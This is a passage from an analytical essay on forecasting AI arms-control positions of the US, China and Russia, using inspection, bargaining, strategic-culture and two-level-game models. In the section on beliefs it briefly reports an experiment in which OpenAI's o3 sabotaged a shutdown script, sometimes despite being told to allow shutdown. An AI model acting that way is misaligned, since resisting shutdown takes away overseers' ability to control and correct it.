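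This minimum is the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because a rival that learns enough from inspections may prefer to attack or build up its own forces instead of keeping the deal. Suppose the inspected state can safely allow inspections that would detect up to 60 percent of attempts. A deal is then possible in the first example, at any detection rate from 44 to 60 percent, but not in the second. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to prove compliance. If spies and satellites already provide the minimum, the states can agree without inspections.

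No such level existed in Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be certain of the suspension, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him. The United States was meanwhile trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

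Britain behaved similarly between the world wars, although it was a democracy with a free press. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Western specialists describe the same reasoning in Beijing as a Chinese culture of opacity. If low stocks led British admirals to reason this way, a shortage of chips alone might lead a Chinese official to do the same.

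Coe and Vaynman cover arms races that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. But they infer the minimum and maximum from what officials wrote and did rather than measuring them as numbers, so the model explains past negotiations more convincingly than it forecasts new ones.

A technology's civilian uses can make both requirements harder to meet. When the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, so the minimum access they need rises. The maximum access governments will allow falls when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement. Warships were widespread but easy to tell from freighters, and spies could count them in the shipyards. Nuclear plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material with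 the same machines, but governments let inspectors in because the plants are separate from most other industry and most of the army.

Satellites became hard to limit by treaty in the 1970s for two reasons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and armies and companies were relying on satellites for more and more tasks. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle wasn't a weapon but could not find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s.

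AI is more like satellites than warships because its different uses are hard to tell apart. Dodge and Hochberg write that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change visible to an inspector. Companies and armies also use much the same chips and models. Large data centres are hard to hide, so satellite images could help verify a limit on building them, but the images can't show what the chips inside are computing. Verifying that would require on-site inspectors or an instrument that reports only what the agreement covers.

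For the United States, China and Russia, the model predicts no inspected cap on training unless such an instrument exists. It does not rule out statements of principle or hotlines, which need no inspection. It also predicts that some of the three will object to inspections more strongly than others, because inspections are riskier for a closed state, and riskier still where the military runs the sites. Inspections would expose China's chip shortage and smuggled hardware, and would require Russia to open military facilities in wartime. The United States has less to hide, since private firms own most of the data centres and the press writes about them constantly, so it should be more willing than the other two to propose inspections. It may be less willing to accept foreign inspections of its own laboratories, which hold valuable trade secrets.

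### Who can move whom

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has forecast negotiations for governments and businesses since the 1980s. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes his original model and a more complex successor. For the original, experts place each actor's current bargaining position on a scale, then estimate its influence (how far it could persuade the others if everyone tried their hardest) and salience (how much it cares about the issue).

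Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the code for his group decision model, and he has never published it. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith reconstructed the model from his papers and reproduced his results closely enough to show how it works. They also point out that he has not described in the open literature how he collects data from experts.

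Suppose the issue is how strictly to limit frontier training, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a low cap with resident inspectors). The numbers in this example are invented. An actor's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience, or how much it cares about the issue.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| China | 50 | 70 | 70% | 49 |
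| Russia | 80 | 15 | 40% | 6 |

The first estimate is the weighted median, the position with half the total weight of 115 on either side. The United States alone has more than half the weight, so the estimate is its position, 10, which means almost no limit.

The model then calculates whether each actor should challenge each of the others. If the United States presses China to accept its position, Russia will side with China, whose position is nearer its own. The United States has 60 of the 115 units of weight, so it has a 52 percent chance of winning a contest. China's salience of 70 percent also means a 30 percent chance that it gives way without a contest. Together, these give the United States about a 67 percent chance of getting what it wants. It compares this gamble with what it expects from leaving China alone, and challenges if the gamble looks better. The model repeats these calculations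 for each pair of actors, and positions shift from round to round until the issue settles.

The example also shows how fragile such a forecast can be. If American salience falls from 60 to 50 percent, the United States no longer has half the weight, and the median jumps from 10 to China's 50, while the weighted mean rises only from 31 to 33. Any expert could misjudge by ten points how much Washington cares about AI safety, and that concern could change by as much in a week.

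Bueno de Mesquita cites evaluations that found the original model right about 90 percent of the time in more than 1,700 cases, but concedes that most don't explain how they measured accuracy. One critic noted that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. But according to the CIA evaluation in question, the model was exactly right about 60 percent of the time and the analysts half as often. The model did less well on European Union decisions, where the political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted mean, simple enough to work out on paper, did as well as the more complex models or better. Bueno de Mesquita replies that he built his model for bargaining with threats in the background, which is rare in the European Union. Talks between the United States, China and Russia should suit it better.

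With inputs like those in the example, the model predicts that the American position on training will prevail, that China will come under pressure to move towards it, and that Russia will have little effect. If the issue were AI in nuclear command, Russia's influence would be close to that of the United States. But the model can't predict a state's opening position, because that is one of the inputs. Pashley's *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* reports that researchers who used a similar method before the 2015 talks took their numbers from UN submissions and conversations with negotiators.

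### Where the models disagree

For a common cap on training with inspections, the four models give these forecasts:

| Model | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Refuses | Favours it | Favours it |
| Sprinz and Vaahtoranta | Resists, less if it feels exposed | Resists, less if it feels exposed | Favours it or doesn't mind |
| Coe and Vaynman | Refuses the inspections | Refuses them more firmly | Refuses them more firmly |
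| Bueno de Mesquita | Holds its position | Comes under pressure to give way | Has little effect |

An American refusal would do almost nothing to help distinguish the material explanations from the cultural one, since all of them either expect it or allow for it. China's response would be more informative. If China supported a cap in general terms but resisted the inspections, it would be behaving as a state that is behind and has something to hide, and both structural realism and Coe and Vaynman would be partly right.

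Russia would be the most interesting of the three because a cap on training would barely limit it but would restrain two stronger powers. If Russia still refused, the limits on its own training could not be the reason. It might be protecting secrets, which a diplomat could test by offering a version with inspections only in countries that train frontier models. If Russia refused that version too, its refusal would be hard to explain without the desire for equal rank that the cultural account attributes to Moscow.

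### Interests depend on beliefs

Acid rain was already killing trees in West Germany before the government changed its policy in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it was damaging their forests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that, as this case implies, a state acts on the vulnerability it perceives. They likewise expect China to favour large cuts in emissions if it comes to see rising seas as a greater threat to its low-lying coast.

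A critic can object to all four models that a state's exposure to AI depends on what its officials believe, and that those beliefs may come from the national habits of mind the models are meant to do without. Bueno de Mesquita's salience is a belief about what matters, and Coe and Vaynman's maximum is a belief about what a rival would do with a secret. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet leaders came to accept inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

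The objection has particular force for AI because nobody can measure the damage by counting it, as foresters can count dead trees. Dodge and Hochberg describe a May 2025 experiment in which the group Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg call it "incredibly important" to find some way of controlling the spread of such systems, yet they conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. Another reader could take the same experiment as a reason to negotiate.

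Their decisive reason is the conviction that China would cheat on any agreement. They cite Colin Gray, the strategist of "national styles", who argued that meaningful arms control between strategic-cultural adversaries is politically impossible. So one of the most forceful arguments from power about AI relies on a belief about how foreigners behave. If American officials share that belief and pass it on, it is part of American strategic culture.

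Defenders of the material models can reasonably reply that beliefs aren't necessarily culture. The Germans revised theirs within a few years of seeing the evidence, which is not how people treat inherited convictions. Some inputs to the models hardly depend on belief, such as the number of chips a country has or the share of national income that a cap would cost. And in Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival's intentions stop mattering once monitoring is good enough to catch cheating and safe enough to allow. But beliefs about foreigners matter most where evidence is thin and monitoring is poor, as is the case with advanced AI.

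The beliefs that shape a country's policy can also be those of individual leaders. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a study by Yasuko Kawashima, who interviewed experts about the climate policies of five industrialised countries. For the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, the experts named political leaders as one of the most decisive factors. These leaders pushed for lower emissions regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost. Neither a count of national costs nor a theory of Dutch or Japanese tradition would have accounted for their influence.

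Forecasters risk circular reasoning here. An analyst might conclude that China must feel vulnerable to AI because it signed an agreement, then use that vulnerability to explain why it signed. To avoid this, analysts need to estimate what officials fear from separate evidence, such as what they spent on protection before the talks began. If officials in Washington and Beijing then saw the same evidence of danger and faced similar costs, but still disagreed for years about how serious the danger was, the material models could not explain the difference.

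## Views that combine culture and interest

A belief about security can begin as a sensible response to weakness and outlast it. Officials in the same country can also hold different beliefs and compete to set its policy. Scholars who start from either possibility need both culture and interest to explain a state's position, and they make some forecasts that neither main camp would expect.

### A tradition learned from weakness

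Americans in nuclear talks with China often ask why Beijing won't accept the modest safeguards that Moscow accepted during the Cold War, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, answers that those measures addressed a danger both superpowers faced, that the other might strike first because it feared an attack. China was much weaker than either and worried more about whether any of its weapons would survive an attack so that it could strike back.

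Wu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks Chinese leaders learned from experience what arms control was for. In January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War, they decided to build the bomb. In 1963, before China had tested a nuclear weapon, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring it into a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Beijing called the treaty a "big fraud", as Rust (2025) recounts in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*. Chinese officials came to expect the superpowers to finish their own testing and then restrict everyone else's, though China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996. Wu's article, *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), describes the resulting tradition of protecting military modernisation, building capability before offering reassurance, and keeping secrets.

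China's secrecy about its warheads could be plain self-interest. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China's early arsenal was so small that it could hardly have survived an attack, and hiding its size was the only protection. The British Admiralty reasoned the same way about its depleted stocks in 1932. But the secrecy also fits the definition of strategic culture, because it is a tradition that officials share and pass on. It has little to do with the ancient culture that the Chinese government cites. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) bases the country's policy partly on a "cultural tradition of harmony", and nobody would have predicted secrecy about warheads from that tradition.

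Wu urges China to "update its core beliefs" about arms control as its arsenal grows. His advice suggests that secrecy began as a way to serve China's interests and has become a habit. If Chinese policy simply followed interest, it would change without his urging once secrecy stopped being useful.

The growth of China's arsenal should eventually show which reading is right. Wu cites estimates that the stockpile rose from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and that China is building 320 missile silos. He does not expect China to accept limits on its weapons while it is so far behind, but he thinks a more secure China could come to value risk reduction. Structural realism predicts the opposite, that a state that is behind will welcome limits on others and lose interest as it catches up. If China's position comes from the century of humiliation, there is no reason to expect it to change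 as the arsenal grows, because the memory of the unequal treaties does not depend on the number of warheads.

Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* reports that China was still refusing nuclear arms control negotiations in 2026, despite growing American pressure. That hardly counts against Wu, who expects pressure to fail and regards China as still weak. Rust puts China's deployed warheads at 24, compared with the 1,550 that the last US–Russian treaty allowed each side. But Wu's forecast is hard to refute, because it requires Chinese strategists to believe first that their forces could survive an American strike. American missile defences and plans to target China's new silos give them reasons to doubt this, so if China were still refusing in 2040, Wu could say that they still had doubts.

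It is also unclear whether the habit extends to AI. If it does, China will keep its chip numbers secret while it trails and become more open as the gap closes. But the people who learned the lesson worked on nuclear weapons, whereas Chinese AI companies release some of their best models with open weights. A forecaster would want to know which group had more say over the negotiations.

### Who is in charge

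According to the research company NSI (2023), strategic decisions come out of competition between stakeholders who each have their own strategic culture and interests. Johnston finds militarist, realpolitik and liberal internationalist outlooks within China, which would lead to different answers to the same proposal. For example, Washington might offer to exchange advance notice of large training runs. A militarist official, who sees conflict everywhere and every American gain as a Chinese loss, would treat the offer as spying. A realpolitik official would ask whether the Americans would reveal as much as the Chinese. A liberal internationalist would probably accept and hope that it leads to more cooperation.

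Bloomfield argues that most models of strategic culture make a country look more coherent or slower to change than it is. In his alternative, subcultures within a country disagree about who its friends and enemies are, so they interpret the same material facts differently. For example, an official who sees America as an enemy would see its lead in chips as a threat, while one who sees America as a trading partner would see a reason to keep buying American chips.

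When President Jiang Zemin visited Tokyo in 1998, for example, he concentrated on Japan's wartime record, and the Japanese prime minister refused to give him a formal written apology. Premier Zhu Rongji played the issue down when he visited in 2000. A source familiar with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's deliberations told Goldstein (*An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy*, 2003) that the later visit was a victory for advisers who wanted Japan inside a regional economic community. The wartime history was the same for both visits, and the balance of power had barely changed. This is one insider's account, though, and China may also have noticed that the first approach had failed.

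On this view, a state's position can reverse as soon as a different group takes over, which neither inherited beliefs nor chip counts would predict. The position can also survive a large shift in the balance of power if the same people stay in charge.

Johnston warns against "maximum difference imaging." Analysts who expect the Chinese to think differently from Americans may overlook officials in both capitals who think alike. A realpolitik official in Beijing may have more in common with a counterpart in Washington than with a Chinese militarist. Two such officials wouldn't trust each other, but both would understand a deal in which each side reveals the same amount. The forecast therefore depends on who is in charge in both countries.

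Outsiders often don't know who is in charge in Beijing, and the diplomats they meet may not make the decisions. Goldstein cites interviews by the political scientist Thomas Christensen that suggest the Chinese military strongly disdains Foreign Ministry officials.

### What diplomats learn from each other

Those diplomats may also change their views while they negotiate. Johnston wrote in a 2003 chapter, *Socialization in International Institutions*, that most theorists saw two ways for an institution to make its members more cooperative. It can reward and punish them, or strengthen groups at home that already wanted to cooperate, and neither requires anyone to want something new. Johnston added socialisation, in which contact with other members changes what officials do without any reward, threat or shift in power at home.

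*Social States* (Johnston 2007) looks at Chinese diplomats in four security forums between 1980 and 2000 and distinguishes three mechanisms by which the forums could change their conduct. In mimicry, a delegation new to a forum copies the others because it isn't sure how else to behave. Social influence works through status, so a diplomat may accept a text he still thinks is bad for his country because refusing would leave it isolated and embarrassed. Persuasion changes his mind about the text.

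Johnston concludes that growing contact of this kind led China to accept stricter arms control commitments. The evidence is hard to check. It comes largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, according to *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012), a review of the book. Olson also points to cases that Johnston concedes may count against the theory, such as China's refusal to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines. But the United States and Russia also refused, so China was not isolated among the great powers.

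If Johnston is right, social influence makes a state more likely to accept a proposal in front of a hundred governments than in a private meeting with the Americans, provided that most of those governments favour it. A material model gives the same forecast for both settings if the terms are the same. The effects of persuasion should also last longer than those of social influence, because a persuaded official will keep defending an agreement after other states leave it, while one who signed to avoid embarrassment has less reason to stay.

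Wu seems to contradict this. He thinks criticising China in international forums is counterproductive, and cites the first Trump administration's failed attempt in 2020 to shame China into nuclear talks. Both views could be right if Chinese officials become defensive when a rival criticises them but reconsider when the criticism comes from governments whose respect they want. For AI, that would mean China is more likely to give way to a request from African and Asian governments than to the same request from Washington.

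### The bargain at home

A negotiator also has to satisfy people at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game, because a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that people at home would approve. Two governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

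Suppose China would accept up to 40 inspections of its data centres a year, while a bare majority of the US Senate would approve a treaty with at least 20 and two thirds would approve one with at least 30. (The numbers are invented.) If a treaty needed only a simple majority, the two governments could settle on anything from 20 to 40. If it needed every senator's vote and one senator insisted on 50, no agreement would be possible. The Senate's actual two-thirds rule leaves a narrower range of 30 to 40, which helps the American negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept fewer than 30. American officials used this kind of leverage in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, when they warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators.

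The Senate needs only a simple majority to amend a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Putnam points out that both sides have to ratify the same text, so an amendment can block a treaty unless the other country accepts the change.

A legislature can reverse a country's position within a few years. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999, though neither American culture nor American power had changed much. Sandia National Laboratories (2021) notes that a majority of senators did not see the treaty's merits, so the two-thirds vote required for ratification was not the reason it failed. Changes of president have also reversed the American position on climate policy more than once.

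Putnam also offers an explanation for American reluctance that doesn't depend on a belief in exceptionalism. In a large, self-sufficient country, most people lose little if negotiations fail, so they have less reason to approve an imperfect agreement. This explanation would weaken if Americans came to fear an AI disaster that only an agreement could prevent.

Ratification need not be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty, and the Chinese army could block an agreement on military AI without any vote. Divisions at home can also help produce a deal. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a stimulus that he publicly resisted but privately wanted. American officials who favoured lower oil imports invited foreign governments to press the United States harder. Foreign pressure worked because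 a powerful minority in each government already wanted what other countries were demanding. A similar minority in Beijing might welcome an American demand that a united leadership would reject.

The leader's reputation matters too. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) ask why hawkish presidents find it easier to get arms control treaties through the Senate. In their model, a politician's payoff is

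(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the politician's own country spends on its military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by g, which is how much the politician cares about winning it. Hawks have a high g. Suppose both countries spend 4 percent and a treaty would cut both to 2 percent. With illustrative values of g, the payoffs are:

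| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival stays at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.25) | 1.085 | 1.105 | 1.063 |
| Dove (g = 0.09) | 1.005 | 1.025 | 1.010 |

A hawkish president gains from a treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can infer from the president's signature that the rival can probably be trusted. They can't infer this from a dovish president's signature, because a dove comes out ahead even if the rival cheats. A dovish president therefore needs the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject, and usually has to agree to military spending that the treaty doesn't cover in exchange.

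Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Presidents Nixon and George W. Bush easily won ratification of their treaties. President Carter was close to winning approval for his by raising defence spending when a series of crises turned opinion against the Soviet Union. President Obama succeeded after agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Four treaties are a small sample, and their terms differed. But if the pattern holds for AI, a president known for wanting to slow AI down might have to promise the Pentagon more money for military AI to win ratification of a treaty limiting civilian AI.

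A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate for approval, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. Kreps and colleagues note that carrying out such an agreement may still require new laws. The two-thirds rule gives presidents a reason to prefer informal commitments, and American exceptionalism predicts the same preference. The two explanations predict different responses to a binding executive agreement. If the Senate is the only obstacle, a president should be willing to sign one, but an administration that distrusts foreign rules should resist it as it would a treaty.

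### The danger of explaining everything

A view that combines culture and interest has more causes to choose from than a purely cultural or material one, so an analyst who picks among them after the event can explain any outcome. If China agrees next year to report its largest training runs to an international body, Wu could point to China's growing confidence, Johnston to the rise of liberal officials or to years of contact with foreign diplomats, and Putnam to a wider win-set. If China refuses, Wu could cite an old habit, Johnston the influence of militarists or too small an audience, and Putnam the army's veto. Putnam concedes part of this problem when he writes that any testable version of the two-level game "must be rooted in a theory of domestic politics", but he doesn't supply one.

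A view can include several causes, since governments act for several reasons. But the analyst should settle the inputs before the government decides, and accept that some outcomes would prove the view wrong.

| View | What the analyst must settle beforehand | What it must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tradition | When China's forces count as secure, and how long the habit should last after that | China still refusing launch notices and similar measures after that time |
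| Competing subcultures | Which group is in charge, judged by appointments and internal debates | A reversal while the same group stays in charge and its outlook does not change |
| Socialisation | Which officials took part in which talks, and how isolated a refusal would leave the state | Officials without such contact changing their positions just as much |
| Two-level game | Whose approval the agreement needs, and what those people would accept | Ratification of an agreement outside that range |

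These inputs are much easier to estimate for the United States than for China or Russia. Senators give speeches and cast recorded votes, so an analyst can estimate whether a treaty has the support of two thirds of the Senate before it arrives there. For China, the best evidence of which group prevailed is often the decision itself, which comes too late to use in a prediction.

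## How to test the explanations fairly

To test a cultural forecast fairly, researchers need evidence of a government's beliefs that is independent of the decision those beliefs are supposed to explain. Scholars of strategic culture have argued since the 1990s about whether anyone can separate beliefs from decisions.

### Ideas, behaviour and the Ming dynasty

Johnston wants a definition of strategic culture that research could prove wrong, so he limits it to ideas and leaves out behaviour. For his book on the Ming dynasty, he read classic Chinese military texts to find which strategies they favoured, then looked separately at what Ming leaders did. He described two cultures, which he called Mencian, after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, and "parabellum", from the Latin maxim about preparing for war (Poore, 2003, *What is the context?*). If the Ming had mostly made concessions when they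 could have attacked, the parabellum account would have failed. Critics can say that Johnston misread the texts or the campaigns, but they know what evidence would count against him.

Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, compares this method to a doctor's belief that bodies and minds are entirely separable. He argues that culture includes habits and preferred methods as well as ideas, and that everyone who makes strategy has grown up in one. "Germans cannot help but be Germans", he writes, even when they have to fight in a way they dislike. In his view, culture is the context of behaviour, so it can't be a separate cause of it.

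Gray's best example is Britain in the First World War. Britain had long relied on its navy, yet from 1916 to 1918 it fought a land war on the Continent with a mass army. Gray thinks strategic culture explains why this role felt so alien to the British, but not why they took it on. He therefore wouldn't accept the army of 1916 as a failed prediction in a test of the theory, because he never claimed to predict what Britain would do.

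If Gray is right, culture can't predict what a state will sign. He more or less accepts this, since he thinks scholars of culture are more useful for interpreting what a state has done than for forecasting what it will do. Gray (2006), in *Out of the Wilderness*, goes further and doubts that either strategy or culture can be studied with the scientific method. He compares the search for a general theory of strategic culture to nearly ninety years of research on the causes of war, most of which he considers wasted. On this view, a negotiator could still learn from a Chinese refusal of inspectors, such as whether Beijing objects to foreigners or to disclosure, and use that to write a better second draft. But she could not have predicted the refusal, and no one could count it as a success for the theory.

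But Gray also writes that the United States is relatively poor at special operations for ultimately cultural reasons, and that Germany and Russia are unlikely to do well in surface naval warfare. Twomey (2008), in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*, objects that such statements strongly imply predictions, and that material constraints explain the same patterns just as easily. Twomey adds that if the leading proponents of strategic culture believe it can't predict, they should tell Washington so, because officials there are interested in "how tomorrow's world works".

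Poore finds another inconsistency. Gray allows that geography and other constraints can stop a state from acting on its culture, but those constraints then look like causes outside culture, and one can ask how much each contributed. According to Poore, Johnston seized on this concession in his 1999 reply, *Strategic cultures revisited*. Poore instead denies that material facts have any meaning apart from the culture that interprets them. This is at least consistent, but it abandons causal explanation and, with it, the kind of forecast a negotiator needs.

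Johnston's method has a weakness too. *Refining Strategic Culture*, a later article on the dispute, raises the question of where a culture comes from if behaviour never shapes it. In Johnston's model, ideas shape decisions but not the reverse, yet officials also learn from what their state has done. Chinese nuclear secrecy, which by Wu's account began as a response to weakness and became a habit, is an example. A forecaster can deal with this by using only beliefs recorded before a negotiation. Those beliefs may well come from earlier conduct, but they can't come from the decision the forecaster is trying to predict. Gray may be right that the line between ideas and behaviour is artificial, but without one no cultural forecast can be proved wrong.

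### Desch's four kinds of weak case

The political scientist Michael Desch had a different complaint. In his 1998 article *Culture Clash*, he conceded that scholars can define culture clearly enough to test it, but argued that they had chosen cases that proved little. Duffield, Farrell and colleagues debated the article in *Isms and Schisms* (1999), an exchange of letters. John Duffield's letter quotes Desch's main conclusion, that the new cultural theories are at best "sometimes useful as a supplement to realist theories".

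Desch objected to four kinds of case:

- Most likely cases are those in which a cultural theory ought to succeed if it ever does. A state that signs a harmless declaration praising its own traditions has given the theory a very easy test.
- In indistinguishable cases, realism predicts the same outcome. Twomey's example is Japan during the Cold War. Its restraint may have come from a pacifist culture, but Japan was also an island with a superpower for an ally.
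- In disputable cases, other scholars contest the account of what happened. Twomey, for instance, thinks that the "astrategic" culture Gray found in the United States was only one of several competing views in Washington.
- Premature cases are those whose outcome nobody knows yet. Desch put Germany and Japan after the Cold War in this group.

He argued that cultural theories could replace realism only if they outperformed it in hard cases, where a theory is least expected to succeed. For culture, a hard case is one where power and cost strongly favor one choice and the state's traditions favor the other. If Russia refused a cap on training, that might qualify, but an American refusal would not.

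Desch credited the cultural theorists of the Cold War with making clear predictions that could be checked against events and rival theories, but he thought most of those predictions had failed. Gray quotes his verdict that this work was "largely discredited", and notes that Johnston had accused the same scholars of making untestable claims. Desch and Johnston may both be right, but about different claims. No event could disprove that Russian history influenced Soviet strategy in some way. Snyder's warning about limited nuclear war was specific enough to test, but only if such a war took place.

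More recent evidence mostly supports Desch. Twomey examined whether Chinese tradition influenced China's nuclear strategy and its policy towards North Korea. He considered several deeply held themes, including attitudes to first strikes and to hierarchy between states, and found that none had meaningfully shaped either policy. He calls the failures "damning" because these should have been easy tests.

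Twomey is much more impressed by research on the cultures of armed services. Jeffrey Legro, for example, studied chemical weapons, submarine attacks on merchant ships and strategic bombing in the Second World War. In such work, the cultural prediction differs from the realist one and comes true. Twomey's explanation is that an armed service can impose a single culture through training and promotion, while a nation has many traditions and its leaders can choose whichever justifies what they already want. If that is right, a forecaster may learn more from the culture of the Chinese army than from China's national culture.

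### Whether realism passes

Duffield accuses Desch of requiring cultural theories to explain their hardest cases without holding realism to the same standard. A case that is easy for one theory is often hard for the other, so the easy cultural successes that Desch dismisses may also be cases that realism fails to explain.

Germany and Japan are Duffield's main evidence. From 1990 onwards, prominent realists expected both countries to seek nuclear weapons now that the Cold War was over. Neither had done so when Duffield wrote in 1999, and neither has them today. Desch answered that it was too early to tell, but he didn't say how long to wait. Duffield thought a theory of policy should predict the timing of a change to within less than a decade. A realist can reply that the American nuclear umbrella removed the need for a German or Japanese bomb. That is plausible, but it would have been more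 convincing if realists had included it in their original forecast.

Material causes aren't always easier to measure than cultural ones, either. Kenneth Waltz's realist theory, the best known, includes population, territory, resources, economy, military strength, political stability and competence among a state's capabilities, but doesn't rank them. An analyst who can decide afterwards which of the seven mattered has as much freedom as one who picks among national traditions. Desch also concedes that culture may explain more when states adjust slowly to a new balance of power, when they act against it, or when it doesn't favor a clear course of action. Duffield suspects that these cases include most of the situations anyone wants explained.

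Theo Farrell (1999), in another of the letters, would drop the search for crucial tests and compare realism and culturalism as rival research programmes. That may suit scholars, who can take decades to judge a programme, but it is less useful for a negotiation that is only months away.

So realism has not clearly passed the test that Desch set for cultural theories. Its failures are a good reason to judge both by the same rules, though they don't show that the cultural theories are right.

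### Three rules

A prediction has to follow from evidence that predates the decision. For a cultural theory, this means texts, training materials and internal debates from before the proposal was made, not a minister's later speech explaining the refusal. For a material theory, it means chip counts, budgets and costs at the time. The analyst also has to give a date by which the predicted position should appear. Without one, the prediction can never be shown to be wrong, as happened with realism's prediction that Germany would acquire nuclear weapons.

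A fair test needs cases in which the rival theories predict different things. Duffield points out that Desch himself recommends what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a "three-cornered fight", in which two theories are tested against the evidence and against each other. If culture and interest both predict that a state will sign, its signature is no reason to prefer either explanation, however often this happens. This rule excludes many cases, including most declarations.

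Both theories also have to beat a persistence forecast, which predicts that a state will do what it did last time. That forecast requires no knowledge of strategic culture or chip production. A theory that can't beat it may still help people understand a decision, but a negotiator doesn't need the theory to predict one.

### Why doing the same again is hard to beat

The UN General Assembly votes on many of the same resolutions every year, often in nearly identical words. The political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten have used these repeated texts to track governments' positions from the 1940s onwards. Most positions change slowly, with occasional jumps such as Eastern Europe's shift towards the West around 1990.

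Votes on the annual resolution against the American embargo on Cuba show how accurate a persistence forecast, which assumes a country will repeat its last vote, can be. In the 32 votes from 1992 to 2024, the United States voted no every time except in 2016, when it abstained. A persistence forecast would have been right for 29 of the 31 votes after the first. Both errors would have come from the same episode, the change in 2016 and the change back in 2017.

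Political experts have trouble matching forecasts of this kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts predict political and economic events in a project that ran for almost twenty years. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts did poorly against simple formulas that extrapolated from the past. He also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts because the questions were difficult and included no "dumb" ones, on which expert knowledge would have shown.

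Later work was more encouraging. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews a forecasting tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, lists several methods that improve forecasts, including grouping the most accurate forecasters in teams and combining many people's estimates with a well-tuned formula. So people can learn to forecast politics better, and persistence, the forecast that nothing will change, is a minimum standard for a theory.

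Predicting that a state will repeat its last position is a weak standard in some cases. The embargo vote has little consequence for the United States and happens every year, whereas a treaty with inspections may come up once in a generation and never on the same terms. For AI, there is often no earlier position to repeat. The forecaster then has to use the closest precedent, and must choose it before the outcome is known, because two people might reasonably pick different ones, such as nuclear inspections and chemical inspections.

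Persistence also never predicts a change, which is what negotiators most want to foresee. If a state has a previous position, a theory can beat persistence only when that position changes. A theory that correctly predicted both the American abstention in 2016 and the return to voting no in 2017 would deserve attention even if it did no better than persistence on the other thirty votes.

### Scoring a forecast

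Counting right and wrong answers treats a forecaster who was 55 percent sure the same as one who was 99 percent sure. The Brier score accounts for confidence. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chance that China will accept each of four proposals, and China accepts three. Each forecaster gives a single probability for all four proposals.

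| Forecast | Squared gap for each acceptance | Squared gap for the refusal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | (3 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | (3 × 0.09 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | (3 × 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.25 |

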